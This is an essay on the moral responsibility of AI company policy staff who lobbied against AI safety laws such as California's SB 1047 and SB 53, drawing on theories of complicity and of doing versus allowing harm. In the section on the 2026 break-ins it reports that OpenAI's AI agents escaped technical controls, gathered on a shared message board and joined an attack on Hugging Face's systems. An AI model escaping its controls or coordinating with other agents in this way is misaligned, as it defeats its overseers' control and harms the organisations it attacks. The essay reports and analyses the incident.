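The campaign may have had more effect on the states. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act shortly after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, on the condition that the act be rewritten. The timing suggests that the order influenced her, but she may have preferred to match California's law, which the rewritten version resembled. Trump also had political reasons to favor light regulation that did not depend on a trade association's lobbying.

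In Colorado, outsiders can at least identify one action by a company, because xAI sued over the state's AI Act. But the Justice Department also sued, so Colorado would have faced a legal challenge even without xAI's lawsuit.

Claims of credit need the same scrutiny as accusations. Anthropic may have fought preemption as hard as Amodei says, but 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium, so one company's lobbying probably didn't decide the result. Anthropic may have done more to stop later attempts at preemption before they reached a vote.

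### From the industry to the employee

If ten companies oppose a bill that any six of them could have defeated, the ten together defeated it, but it would still have failed if any one of them had not opposed it. The SB 1047 veto may be a similar case. The industry's combined opposition probably made the veto more likely, but OpenAI could perhaps have stayed silent without changing the result. A company's own influence is easier to see when it asks for something unusual, as Anthropic did in its long list of amendments.

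One employee usually has even less influence. Hank Dempsey signed Anthropic's letter, but Amodei says he wrote most of it himself. If Dempsey had refused to sign, a colleague could have signed it instead, and Wiener would have read much the same arguments.

Some people are harder to replace. Few others at a start-up would have had a former minister's contacts, as O did. One expert told Wei and colleagues that an executive at a major AI company had more influence in policy debates partly because of their many personal relationships. Lehane, who reportedly led OpenAI's decision to introduce its own ballot measure, can change both what a company lobbies for and how effectively it does so.

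Junior staff can matter too when nobody checks their work, as may have happened with the draft federal bill that Amodei says he never read. If Congress had enacted the bill's preemption clause, the states' loss of power would have been easier to trace to a few Anthropic employees than Newsom's veto is to anyone at OpenAI.

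## Was it wrong to weaken these rules?

An employee whose work weakened a rule is complicit only if that work contributed to a wrong, so anyone who blames policy staff has to say what the wrong was. If SB 1047 was a bad bill, for example, helping to defeat it by honest means was a public service.

### Three possible wrongs

The most obvious reason it could be wrong to weaken a rule is that doing so allows a harm the rule would have prevented. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, and a test that SB 1047 required would have revealed the danger. The terrorist is most to blame, but the staff who fought the bill helped to block the test. Weakening the rule is wrong for this reason only if the harm happens and the rule was good enough to stop it.

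Imposing a risk may also be wrong in itself. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the other people on the road, and a company that releases a poorly tested model may wrong people even if nothing happens. Imposing a risk isn't always wrong, since every car and every medicine exposes someone to a risk they never agreed to. It is more plausibly wrong when the risk is serious, the company could reduce it at reasonable cost, and the people exposed gain little or had no say. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio stressed the need for a public say in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), writing that a democratic process, not "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident," should weigh the risks of powerful open models against their benefits.

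Policy staff can answer that a democratic process did decide, because an elected governor vetoed SB 1047. That is a good answer for Californians, but less good for people elsewhere, who are affected by the same models and had no vote. It also assumes that the governor knew what he was deciding.

The remaining possible wrong is therefore distorting public decision-making. If a company's staff mislead officials, they wrong those officials and the public they represent, whether or not the bill was any good. An employee who lies to defeat a useless bill takes part in this wrong and may contribute to no other. Arguing honestly but mistakenly against a good bill doesn't distort the decision, but the employee who does so may contribute to the risk and to any harm that follows.

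### SB 1047 and SB 53 on their merits

The best argument against SB 1047 was that nobody had worked out the standards it relied on. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, complained in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that developers would have to take "reasonable care" without knowing what a court would count as reasonable. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress who had worked on AI legislation for years, told the Assembly's speaker that the tests the bill needed were "significantly underdeveloped." If nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, requiring companies to measure it may produce only paperwork. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the reports less informative.

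Ball overstated some of this. Under SB 1047, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted as a critical harm only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Ball applied the term to precise instructions for such an attack, which he pointed out users could trick almost any model into giving. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compared the bill's liability rules to penalizing carmakers for accidents. But carmakers do pay when faulty brakes cause a crash, and liability under SB 1047 similarly depended on whether the developer had taken care.

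Supporters thought the duties were modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) noted that companies would assess their own risks and would not need anyone's permission to train or release a model. Employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" to test the most powerful models for severe harms, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

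The two sides disagreed most about what to do while there was little evidence. Ball thought a similar law in the 1980s would have damaged the personal computer industry, and that policy should respond to known facts rather than guesses about a new technology. Bengio and Hinton thought catastrophes might be only years away, so regulators who waited for proof could act too late.

Critics also feared that the bill would harm open models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (2024) that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development, because programmers would worry that the models they built on might disappear. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that her article did not match his understanding of the bill (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*). Bengio pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down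 only the models they controlled.

Ball made a stronger version of Li's objection. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that versions of their models modified by others would not enable critical harm, but anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. So the bill might have ruled out open release for a sufficiently dangerous model. Bengio was prepared to accept limits of this kind because a developer cannot take back a published model. Lofgren and Eshoo thought such limits would achieve little because Californians could download models published in other states.

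The worry about small companies was weaker. Andreessen Horowitz compared the computing threshold to US export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers" less powerful than today's smartphones. But SB 1047 also had dollar thresholds, which would have kept startups out even as computing got cheaper. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that if only a few giant companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulator. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as the blog Astral Codex Ten noted, though some other opponents suspected that the giants had wanted this outcome all along.

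Some of the outside experts had connections of their own, though these don't make their arguments wrong. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's startup had raised $230 million. The office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, helped arrange Bengio's article.

The amended bill was better than its critics claimed, but the missing standards were a real problem. An informed person with nothing to gain could have opposed it in August 2024, so it is hard to call the veto clearly wrong. The case against SB 53 was much weaker, because that law let developers write their own safety frameworks instead of requiring them to meet standards that did not exist.

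### The EU rules and preemption

Mistral argued that the EU should regulate uses rather than models. This was a persuasive argument against treating every general-purpose system as high risk, but a much less persuasive one against testing the most powerful models. A developer can check whether its model could help someone build a weapon, which a hospital renting the model can't do, and when the developer fixes a flaw it can protect all its customers at once.

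Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, as critics of the EU's computing threshold argued, but the final Act allows regulators to include models below the threshold and exempt models above it. Mistral's chief executive later called the Act manageable, which suggests the start-ups had exaggerated the burden, although the final text was also lighter than the one they had fought. The duties to test the most powerful models survived, so if weakening the Act was wrong, it was because of what negotiators dropped, such as basic safety standards for all models. It is hard to tell how much safety those standards would have added.

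Supporters of federal preemption in the United States argue that developers sell nationwide and that federal agencies know the most about weapons. Lofgren and Eshoo added that only the federal government can negotiate AI rules with other countries. They had previously defended California's privacy and clean air laws against preemption, so they did not oppose state power in general.

The main argument against preemption is that Congress may put nothing in place of the state laws. Bengio and Hinton called Congress gridlocked in 2024, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Frontier developers also face less of a patchwork than the industry's counts of state bills suggest. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier laws built around transparency,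 safety frameworks and incident reports.

The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 was the hardest of these proposals to defend. A company that wants one national rule doesn't need to abolish state rules before a national one exists. Ball's argument that it was too early to regulate might justify a pause, but not one that lasts a decade regardless of what AI systems become able to do in that time. Trading state laws for a strong federal standard is easier to defend, because reasonable people can disagree about whether the trade is fair.

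### What the 2026 break-ins prove

Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a shared message board during the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that 700 joined in. Wiener told the site, correctly, that the people who had called such risks science fiction were wrong. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Anthropic had warned in 2024 of serious misuse in "perhaps as little as 1-3 years." That timing was about right, although nobody was misusing OpenAI's models when they broke in. Bengio and Hinton had expected the mistake of weakening SB 1047 to become more evident "within a year," but the clearest evidence took almost two years to appear.

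SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-ins. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, its definition of a safety incident included critical failures of technical controls, which describes the escape well. But this failure may not have raised the risk of critical harm enough to count, and the developer's duty was to report it afterwards. Outside audits might have found the weak controls earlier. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, which is plausible but impossible to check.

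With SB 53, the link between lobbying and a gap in the law is more direct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed changes that lawmakers had made "to address opposition concerns." One limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. After that change, losing control of a model was reportable only if it caused death or injury. This is probably one reason the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, so the gap did little damage in that case.

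Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thinks the federal government should do the regulating, and the attack does not refute that view.

Staff should be judged by what they knew, or could have found out, when they acted. It would be unfair to judge them by what everyone learned later, because a later event could then make an honest memo wrong after it was written. It would also be a mistake to clear someone who ignored good evidence just because no disaster followed.

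Under this standard, some people have a better excuse than others. In August 2024 policy staff could not claim they had never heard of the danger, because prominent scientists and the industry's own employees were warning about it in public, but the evidence was still mostly forecasts. By November 2026 Ziosi could describe once-hypothetical risks as documented. An employee who tells a legislator today that loss of control is speculative has much less excuse than one who said so in 2024.

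### Three employees and one letter

Imagine three analysts at the same company help write a letter against a safety bill that would in fact have prevented serious harm. Maya has studied the bill and thinks it would make things worse. Tom never asked whether it would. Ruth thinks the bill is good and works on the letter anyway.

If Maya took reasonable care in forming her view, she made a mistake but does not deserve much blame for it. A doctor is in a similar position when she prescribes the drug with the best evidence behind it and the patient reacts badly. Maya should still regret what happened and be willing to help repair the law.

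Tom was negligent, because ignorance excuses people only when they couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and he could have read the bill and its supporters' arguments in an afternoon. How much he had to find out depends on his job. Someone who writes the arguments can't rely on colleagues' judgment of the policy, as an assistant who books the meetings usually can. It doesn't help Tom much if he would have agreed with Maya after looking into it, because he was willing to write the letter either way.

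Ruth usually deserves the most blame, because she used her skills to bring about something she believed would endanger people. Her case is different if she favors the bill but has good reason to think her colleagues understand it better. Deferring to their judgment can then be sensible, though not if they have never asked either.

Most policy staff are probably less certain than Maya. Suppose she is 80% confident that a bill would achieve nothing, but thinks there is a 20% chance it would cut the risk of a $100 billion disaster from 10% to 5%. She expects it to cost the economy $1 billion either way. If the bill works, it saves $5 billion on average, so its expected benefit is a fifth of that, or $1 billion. This equals its cost, so if the disaster were any worse, Maya should want the bill to pass even though she thinks it is probably useless. The same method can count against a bill, for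 example if the bill might delay valuable medicines. The estimates must also be honest, because anyone can justify any bill by imagining a large enough disaster.

Maya may also be unsure about a moral question that no forecast can settle, such as whether a company may expose strangers to a small risk of death to benefit many other people. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. One way to deal with it is to look for an action that is acceptable whichever view is right. Asking for a better bill will often be acceptable on every view, but asking for a veto usually won't be.

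### When is a paid belief reasonable?

Sincerity alone does not excuse Maya if she believes what she does because it suits her. In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe, but talks himself into sincerely believing it is and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths when the ship sank, and thought he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

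Psychologists call what the shipowner did motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. It doesn't require conscious dishonesty. A policy employee might look for mistakes when reading a bill's supporters and for quotations when reading its critics, and end up with a sincere opinion shaped largely by the company's interests.

If someone is paid to hold a view, the pay didn't necessarily produce it, because companies often hire people who already agree with them. Ziosi notes that Ball now works at OpenAI, but Ball published his criticisms of SB 1047 long before he joined, so an OpenAI salary can't explain them.

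A belief that someone is paid to hold is more likely to be reasonable if people without a stake reach it from the same evidence, and if the believer can say what would change their mind. Ball wrote in 2024 that if AI became so dangerous that releasing it untested would be wildly irresponsible, something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond, and that he would update his views if he saw evidence of such danger. An employee who can't name any evidence that would change their mind should be suspicious of their own confidence.

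Another test is whether people stick to an argument once it becomes inconvenient. In 2025 OpenAI warned California that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs. A year later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, it asked the state to require safeguards of a kind that it said had caused "great cost and delays" in its own research. The break-ins gave OpenAI a good reason to change its mind, though the two positions look inconsistent. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, also wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that federal safety requirements should apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier.

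### When an amendment helps

Staff who ask for amendments may be improving a bill, weakening it or doing some of both. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, reviewed one early set of changes to it in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He called some of them good clarifications and one a welcome fix, but thought that a new definition of which models the bill covered had severely weakened it. Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed the bill, thought the August amendments had greatly improved it, partly by adding public reporting. If the wrong was exempting dangerous models, an employee who asked only for a clearer definition would have no part in it.

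Weakening a bill can also be necessary to pass it. Besides dropping the audits from SB 53, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and no longer required companies to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Nobody outside Governor Newsom's office can be sure whether he would have vetoed the stronger version. If he would have, the people who negotiated these changes helped to give California a weaker law instead of none, but if he would have signed it, they needlessly deprived the public of the audits.

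Even if the compromise was necessary, not everyone who supported it deserves credit. Sometimes industry opposition is the only reason a strong bill can't pass. A company that was part of that opposition can't claim to have rescued the bill by accepting a weaker version.

Staff who say they want to improve a bill should be able to describe a version their company would support. Anthropic did this in its first letter on SB 1047, although it later stopped short of asking Newsom to sign the bill, which met only some of its requests. If a company keeps asking for changes and never says what would satisfy it, officials have reason to suspect it wants the bill to fail.

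## How do theories of complicity judge a person who lobbies?

A campaign against a safety bill divides the work among many people, and theories of complicity disagree about how to divide the blame. To compare them, suppose that a state bill would require an outside test before a company could release a new model. The company's safety team has warned colleagues that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The bill is a good one, and releasing the model without the test would be wrong. Four employees work to defeat the bill:

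- The strategist decides to seek a veto instead of amendments, and chooses the arguments.
- The researcher writes the technical objections. They are accurate, because the test is still crude, though it would have caught the danger in this model.
- The lobbyist takes the company's case to legislators and the governor's staff.
- The assistant arranges the meetings.

The governor vetoes the bill, and the chief executive releases the model untested. All four employees have read the safety team's warning. The principal wrong is the chief executive's decision to release the model, so the four are at most accomplices to it.

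### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make an accomplice's blame depend on four things: how bad the principal wrong was, how responsible the accomplice was for the act that contributed to it, how much that act contributed, and how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Their cases include aid agencies working in Rwandan refugee camps that the perpetrators of the genocide controlled. Lepora and Goodin combine the four factors like this:

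blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness here means how wrong the act is, not how much blame the person who commits it deserves. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a stranger, and Jim shoots the stranger. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam deserves more blame, because Jim acted under duress. An accomplice can therefore be more to blame than the principal. If the strategist had hidden the safety team's warning from the chief executive, the strategist might be more to blame for the release than the person who ordered it.

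An accomplice is responsible only if they acted voluntarily, knew that their act would contribute to what someone else was doing, and knew that what the other person was doing was wrong. The two knowledge conditions are also met if the accomplice could and should have found out. If any condition fails completely, the accomplice bears no responsibility or blame, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. The threat of losing a job is a much weaker excuse, though it may excuse an assistant who has no savings more than a strategist who owns valuable shares.

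The result is provisional, since helping with a wrong can sometimes be the best option a person has.

### How much did each person contribute?

An act is essential to a wrong if the wrong could not happen without it in any circumstances. Lepora and Goodin call an act potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in some circumstances but not others. A back-up assassin's shot is potentially essential because the killing would depend on it if the first assassin's gun jammed. The back-up assassin is still complicit if the first shot kills the victim.

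Centrality measures how likely an act is to be essential to a wrong. It is the share of the ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the act is necessary. Suppose that, before the governor decides, the bill has a 60% chance of failing: a 20% chance that the technical objections persuade him, a 30% chance that the lobbyist's warning that companies will leave the state sways him, and a 10% chance that he vetoes the bill to save money, whatever the company says.

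The researcher's work is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 20/60, or one third. If nobody else could have got the governor to listen to either argument, the lobbyist's centrality is 50/60, or five sixths. The strategist's is the same if nobody else would have chosen those arguments. The assistant's is close to zero, because a colleague could have booked the meetings. The lobbyist's centrality would also be lower if another equally well-connected lobbyist had been ready to take over.

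Lepora and Goodin base these judgments on what a person could have expected at the time, so the researcher's centrality is still one third even if the governor turns out to have vetoed the bill only to save money.

Proximity also matters. An act counts for less if many other choices and accidents must follow before the wrong occurs. The lobbyist's last meeting with the governor's staff is closer to the release than the researcher's paper is, but the governor and the chief executive still have to decide after either one.

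An early act can count for more if it is irreversible, because it may lock in what follows. Legislators can bring back a vetoed bill, as Scott Wiener did in a weaker form with SB 53, but the ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have stopped states from bringing back their own AI laws while it lasted. By this measure, promoting the moratorium contributed more to any harm that might have followed than lobbying for a veto did.

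### Making a plan and following one

Lepora and Goodin distinguish plan-makers, who help design the wrong, from plan-takers, who follow someone else's design. They imagine two scientists working on a nuclear bomb. One helped plan it. The other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. If defeating the bill was part of the company's plan to release the model untested, the strategist resembles the first scientist and the researcher resembles the second.

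Some plan-takers adopt the plan and try to make it succeed. If a legislator raises an unexpected worry, a lobbyist who has adopted the plan will think of an answer and tell the strategist, who can then change the message. Other plan-takers merely accept the plan and do what it requires of them. An assistant who merely accepts it will book the meetings on the list even after noticing that they are with the wrong committee.

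A signature doesn't reliably show who made a plan. If Dario Amodei's accounts of who wrote each document are accurate, Hank Dempsey was closer to a plan-taker when he signed Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, while the staff who drafted the company's 2026 federal bill were plan-makers. These roles don't settle whether either document contributed to a wrong.

To see how the formula works, give each factor a score from 0 to 1. All four employees get 1 for responsibility, and the release gets 0.8 for badness. The other scores are also invented:

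| | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Lobbyist | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| Researcher | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Assistant | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

This order is plausible, but the formula can produce odd results because it adds shared purpose instead of multiplying it by contribution. If the assistant had badly wanted the company to release the model untested, and scored 0.6 for shared purpose, the total would be 0.64, almost twice the researcher's score, even though the assistant would have booked the same meetings. Such a wish may reflect badly on the assistant, but it hardly makes the assistant answerable for so much more of the release. The formula is more useful for identifying which questions to ask than for calculating a score.

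The scores also depend on which act is treated as the principal wrong. If it were a biological attack by someone using the model, all four would score zero for shared purpose, because nobody at the company wants such an attack, and only their contributions would count.

### What if the bill would have failed anyway?

Many companies may oppose the same bill, and it may fail whatever any one of them does. In his book *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz developed a theory that covers cases like this. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which hundreds of planes contributed to the deaths of about 35,000 people. One airman's absence would have made no difference. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each had a participatory intention, meaning that he intended to do his part in what the group was doing. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*,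 an essay on the book, says that an airman who didn't care about the deaths because he had no effect on the number would be morally defective.

In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) later discussed the US government lawyers who wrote memos arguing that laws against torture did not protect many suspected terrorists. These lawyers mostly did not make the policy, and many of the abuses would probably have happened without them. One of them, John Yoo, insisted that he had kept legal questions separate from policy. Kutz answered that such one-sided memos encouraged the abuse and gave officials cover. He thought it was enough for complicity that the advice could have made a difference.

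The researcher, too, supplies reasons for something others want to do anyway. But the memos bound government agencies, while the governor can ignore the researcher's paper or ask the bill's supporters to answer it. Another difference is that the researcher's objections are accurate. The cases are more alike if the paper leaves out the safety team's warning, because the researcher is then knowingly giving the governor a one-sided account.

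Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that complicity requires a causal contribution. He thinks accomplices make a difference to the world by making a difference to what principals do. If a burglar uses borrowed tools to break into a house, the lender is an accomplice, even if the burglar could have got in without them. But if the loan has no effect on the burglar, the lender has only tried and failed to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

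Causal theories can therefore deal with some of the cases that led Kutz to reject them. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* similarly argues that he oversimplifies the relation between causing an event and being necessary for it.

In a harder case, from Alabama in 1894, the Skelton brothers set out to kill a man named Ross. Their brother-in-law, a judge named Tally, telegraphed an operator to tell him not to deliver a message warning Ross. The court held that Tally's help was enough to make him complicit if it deprived Ross of a single chance of life, even if nobody could show that Ross would have used it. Kutz agrees that Tally was complicit but thinks the court was wrong to treat his help as a cause of the death. If the brothers would have killed Ross anyway, the telegram didn't change the outcome. Staff who help block a safety test are in a similar position when nobody knows whether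 the test would have worked, although they may have had honest reasons for opposing it.

Gardner also considers an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. This can justify his sales only if he made them to prevent the other dealer's sales, which he clearly didn't. Similarly, a lobbyist who took the job for the salary can't justify taking it by saying that a less scrupulous person would otherwise have been hired.

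The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish held that one person can influence another's free choice but can't strictly cause it, because the other person could always have chosen differently (Bazargan-Forward 2017, *Complicity*). He therefore treated complicity as a separate ground of liability, which required only help that could have contributed to the crime.

Bazargan-Forward objects that human choices are not special in this way. Suppose someone asks a friend to commit a murder, and there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it. If the friend does, the person who asked seems just as liable as someone who builds a killing machine with a 60% chance of working. On either view, the lobbyist can't escape responsibility just because the governor was free to sign the bill.

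*Reckless Complicity* (Kadish 1997) discusses people who help with a crime without intending it. Kadish would not count trivial help as complicity, such as showing an arsonist how to fasten the seat belt in a borrowed car. He borrows a test from an early draft of the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for US states. Under that draft, knowing help would have counted only if it "substantially facilitates" the crime. Booking a meeting that anyone could have booked would probably not count under this test.

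### Where the theories rank the four differently

Now change one fact. The lobbyist never hands over the researcher's paper, and the governor vetoes the bill because he fears that companies will leave. Lobbying is legal, and some of these theories concern criminal law, but they can also be applied to moral blame:

| | Lepora and Goodin | Kutz | Gardner | Kadish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Most to blame, as the maker of the plan | Accountable | Accomplice, because the plan worked | Complicit if the aim was an untested release |
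| Lobbyist | Close behind | Accountable | Accomplice, because the warning worked | Complicit with the same aim, and perhaps if merely reckless |
| Researcher | Some blame, because the paper might have mattered | Accountable | Not an accomplice, because the paper had no effect | Complicit with the same aim, because the paper could have helped |
| Assistant | Very little blame | Accountable if booking the meetings was meant as a part in the campaign | Accomplice, because the meetings took place | Probably not complicit without that aim |

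Lepora and Goodin blame the researcher more than the assistant, because the paper had a real chance of affecting the decision when the researcher wrote it. Gardner does the reverse, treating the assistant as an accomplice and the researcher as someone who tried to help and failed. He is right that the paper did not contribute to the release, but the researcher had no control over whether the lobbyist delivered it, so the paper's lack of effect seems a poor reason to blame the researcher less. Employees are better judged by what they could expect their work to do than by its actual effect.

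Kutz's principle identifies who is accountable but doesn't rank them. Under this principle, what a person is accountable for also depends heavily on which group they belong to. The company's own lobbyist takes part in its wider project of developing and releasing models. An outside lobbyist hired only to defeat the bill may take part only in that campaign, and so be accountable for the veto but not the release. Lepora and Goodin would find both lobbyists complicit in the release if both knew about the warning.

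Bazargan-Forward offers another basis for responsibility: authorization. If one person agrees to act on another's behalf, the person who gave the authority can be liable for what the agent foreseeably does, even without having caused it. The strategist would then be answerable for what the lobbyist says at meetings the strategist never attended. The assistant, who authorizes nobody, would bear the least responsibility on this basis. Liability is greater if more is at stake or the agreement is more formal, so a company would be more answerable for a lobbying firm under contract than for an ally with only a loose understanding.

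The order changes again if the wrong is deceiving the governor. Suppose the strategist tells the lobbyist to say the model is safe when both know it isn't. The lobbyist is now a principal, because only the person who tells a lie is the liar. Gardner would call the strategist an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin would probably call both joint wrongdoers, since they share the plan and carry it out together. Bazargan-Forward sees no substantial moral difference between telling a lie and paying someone else to tell it. The researcher and the assistant have no part in this wrong if they had no reason to expect the lie.

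### Is it enough to know?

Suppose the lobbyist wants only a bonus for defeating the bill, and would be just as happy if the chief executive ran the test anyway. Someone might object that this lobbyist isn't complicit in the release, because complicity requires sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. Under the dominant rule in US criminal law, an accomplice must similarly intend to help the crime succeed. In the United Kingdom, according to Kutz, an accomplice need only know that their act will tend to help.

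Lepora and Goodin think knowledge is enough for moral complicity. They criticize Kutz for treating contributing to a project as the same thing as taking part in it. A person who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and people can contribute to a wrong in the same way. Lepora and Goodin add that a knowing contributor always intends something. Someone who writes a check knowing that the recipient will use it to buy weapons and kill people intends at least to write the check.

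The objection also excuses the wrong people. Ruth, the analyst who helps to write the letter against a bill she believes is good, wants to keep her job, not to endanger the public. If complicity required a shared purpose, she might escape blame completely. Her colleague Maya does want to defeat the bill, because after careful study she believes it would do harm. If sharing that purpose and strongly affecting the outcome still aren't enough to condemn Maya, that is because she couldn't reasonably have known that she was contributing to a wrong. Knowledge therefore explains the difference between Ruth and Maya better than purpose does.

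Kadish gives three reasons why the law nevertheless requires intention. An accomplice should be as culpable as the crime requires. People should be able to go about lawful business without worrying about what others might do with their help. And people are generally responsible only for their own choices. He thinks the first two reasons would still allow some kinds of reckless help to be punished, and he suspects that the third, which he finds questionable, has the most influence. He still opposes a broad extension of criminal liability, because he thinks the United States overuses criminal law.

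These reasons have less force against moral blame, which can be slight and carries no prison sentence. Lepora and Goodin claim only that someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong has a case to answer. The assistant might answer that booking a few meetings made almost no difference.

The objection is stronger when staff don't know that a wrong will follow. Most policy employees have no warning from a safety team and know only that weakening a bill might lead to harm. Kadish argues that taking such a risk can still be seriously wrong, as when a police officer leaves a gun unattended in a playground in a high-crime area. But he also points out that each additional person who has to act for the harm to occur makes it less likely, until the risk is too small for the first person's act to count as reckless.

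Several other people's decisions come between lobbying and an attack. Suppose that the lobbyist's work raises the chance that a bill requiring a safety test is vetoed by 10 percentage points. After a veto, there is a 30% chance that the company releases a dangerous model that the test would have stopped, and then a 2% chance that someone uses it in an attack. The chance that the lobbying leads to an attack is 6 in 10,000. That risk would be negligible if an attack would do only minor damage, but if it would kill 10,000 people, the lobbying causes six deaths on average. The veto might still do enough good to justify the risk. A lobbyist who understands the risk and has no reason to take it except a bonus is reckless, even without wanting anyone to be hurt.

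## Is stopping a safeguard worse than building the dangerous system?

The strategist, the lobbyist, the researcher and the assistant helped to defeat a safety test, but engineers at their company built the model that needed testing. The engineers may seem to have done something worse, because they made the danger while the policy staff only helped to remove a precaution against it. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether this kind of difference matters, mostly using examples about boulders, carts and burning buildings.

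### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, uses two cases to introduce the common view that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. In the first, a rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital and passes a third man, who is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The two injured men would die if the worker stopped to free him, so the worker may drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road. The worker may not push it onto the trapped man to get through, even though the outcome would be the same.

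Philippa Foot started the modern debate with an article in 1967. Her classification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes it, depends on a person's relation to the sequence of events that ends in the harm. If a runaway cart injures someone, another person can be involved in four ways:

- initiating the sequence, by pushing the cart down the hill;
- sustaining it, by giving the cart another push when it is about to stop;
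- enabling it, by taking away a rock that would have stopped the cart;
- forbearing to prevent it, by not putting a rock in the way.

Foot counted initiating or sustaining a harmful process as doing harm, and standing by as allowing it. She also counted enabling harm as allowing it, even though the enabler acts by removing an obstacle that would have stopped a harmful process already under way.

By this classification, the OpenAI engineers whose models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 unintentionally helped initiate a harm. Anyone who defeated a rule that would have prevented the break-in only enabled it. The difference is smaller when someone misuses a model. If a terrorist uses it to design a weapon, the terrorist does the harm, while the engineer supplied a tool and the policy staff removed an obstacle.

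The survey argues that whether someone enables harm depends on whether the harmful sequence is "appropriately independent" of their behavior, not on whether it has already begun, although Foot never fully explained what that phrase meant. Staff may therefore count as enabling harm even if their campaign against a bill ends before anyone has trained the dangerous model. A retired politician who opposed the bill could say that the danger came from companies she had nothing to do with. A company's own lobbyist can't say this so easily, because the company both created the danger and had the safeguard removed. Whether the lobbyist shares responsibility for creating the danger depends on how far they joined in the plan to release the model.

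The distinction may also matter less for blame than it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn thought it affects how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less reason to enter someone's home than a neighbor does, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a neighbor, and may be worse. Similarly, it may take less to justify defeating a safety rule than to justify building a dangerous model. But an employee with no good justification for defeating the rule can't claim to be less blameworthy just because defeating it would have been easier to justify.

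### Is removing a barrier as bad as doing harm?

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, gave examples in which removing a barrier seems as bad as killing. A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has placed a self-supporting net below. In one version, the man's enemy pulls the net away and the man dies. In another, the firefighter moves the net to catch two people jumping from a different building. McMahan thought that the enemy kills the man but the firefighter merely lets him die.

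McMahan concluded that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the barrier either needs further effort from that person or is not yet in operation. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

Samuel Rickless replied that enabling harm is always morally equivalent to allowing it. He thought the enemy's malice distorts people's judgment of the first case. In his view, a passerby who moved the net without malice, to save five people, would only be allowing the one to die, as the firefighter does.

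The survey answers with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a net to save his wife from a nearby building. He seems to act permissibly if he takes back his own net from under someone else who is jumping, but not if the net belongs to that person. This is a good reply to Rickless, because malice can't explain the difference. Rickless might say that the second case is worse only because it involves theft, but the theft seems so serious because the owner was depending on the net.

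*Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) asks who has a claim, beyond need, to a barrier that prevents harm. Bob allows harm if he drives away his own car while it is shielding Victor from a boulder, but he does harm if the car belongs to Victor. Woollard applies the same question to trade agreements between rich and poor countries. Whether rich countries contribute to poverty by negotiating harsh terms depends partly on who has a claim to the protections that the terms remove.

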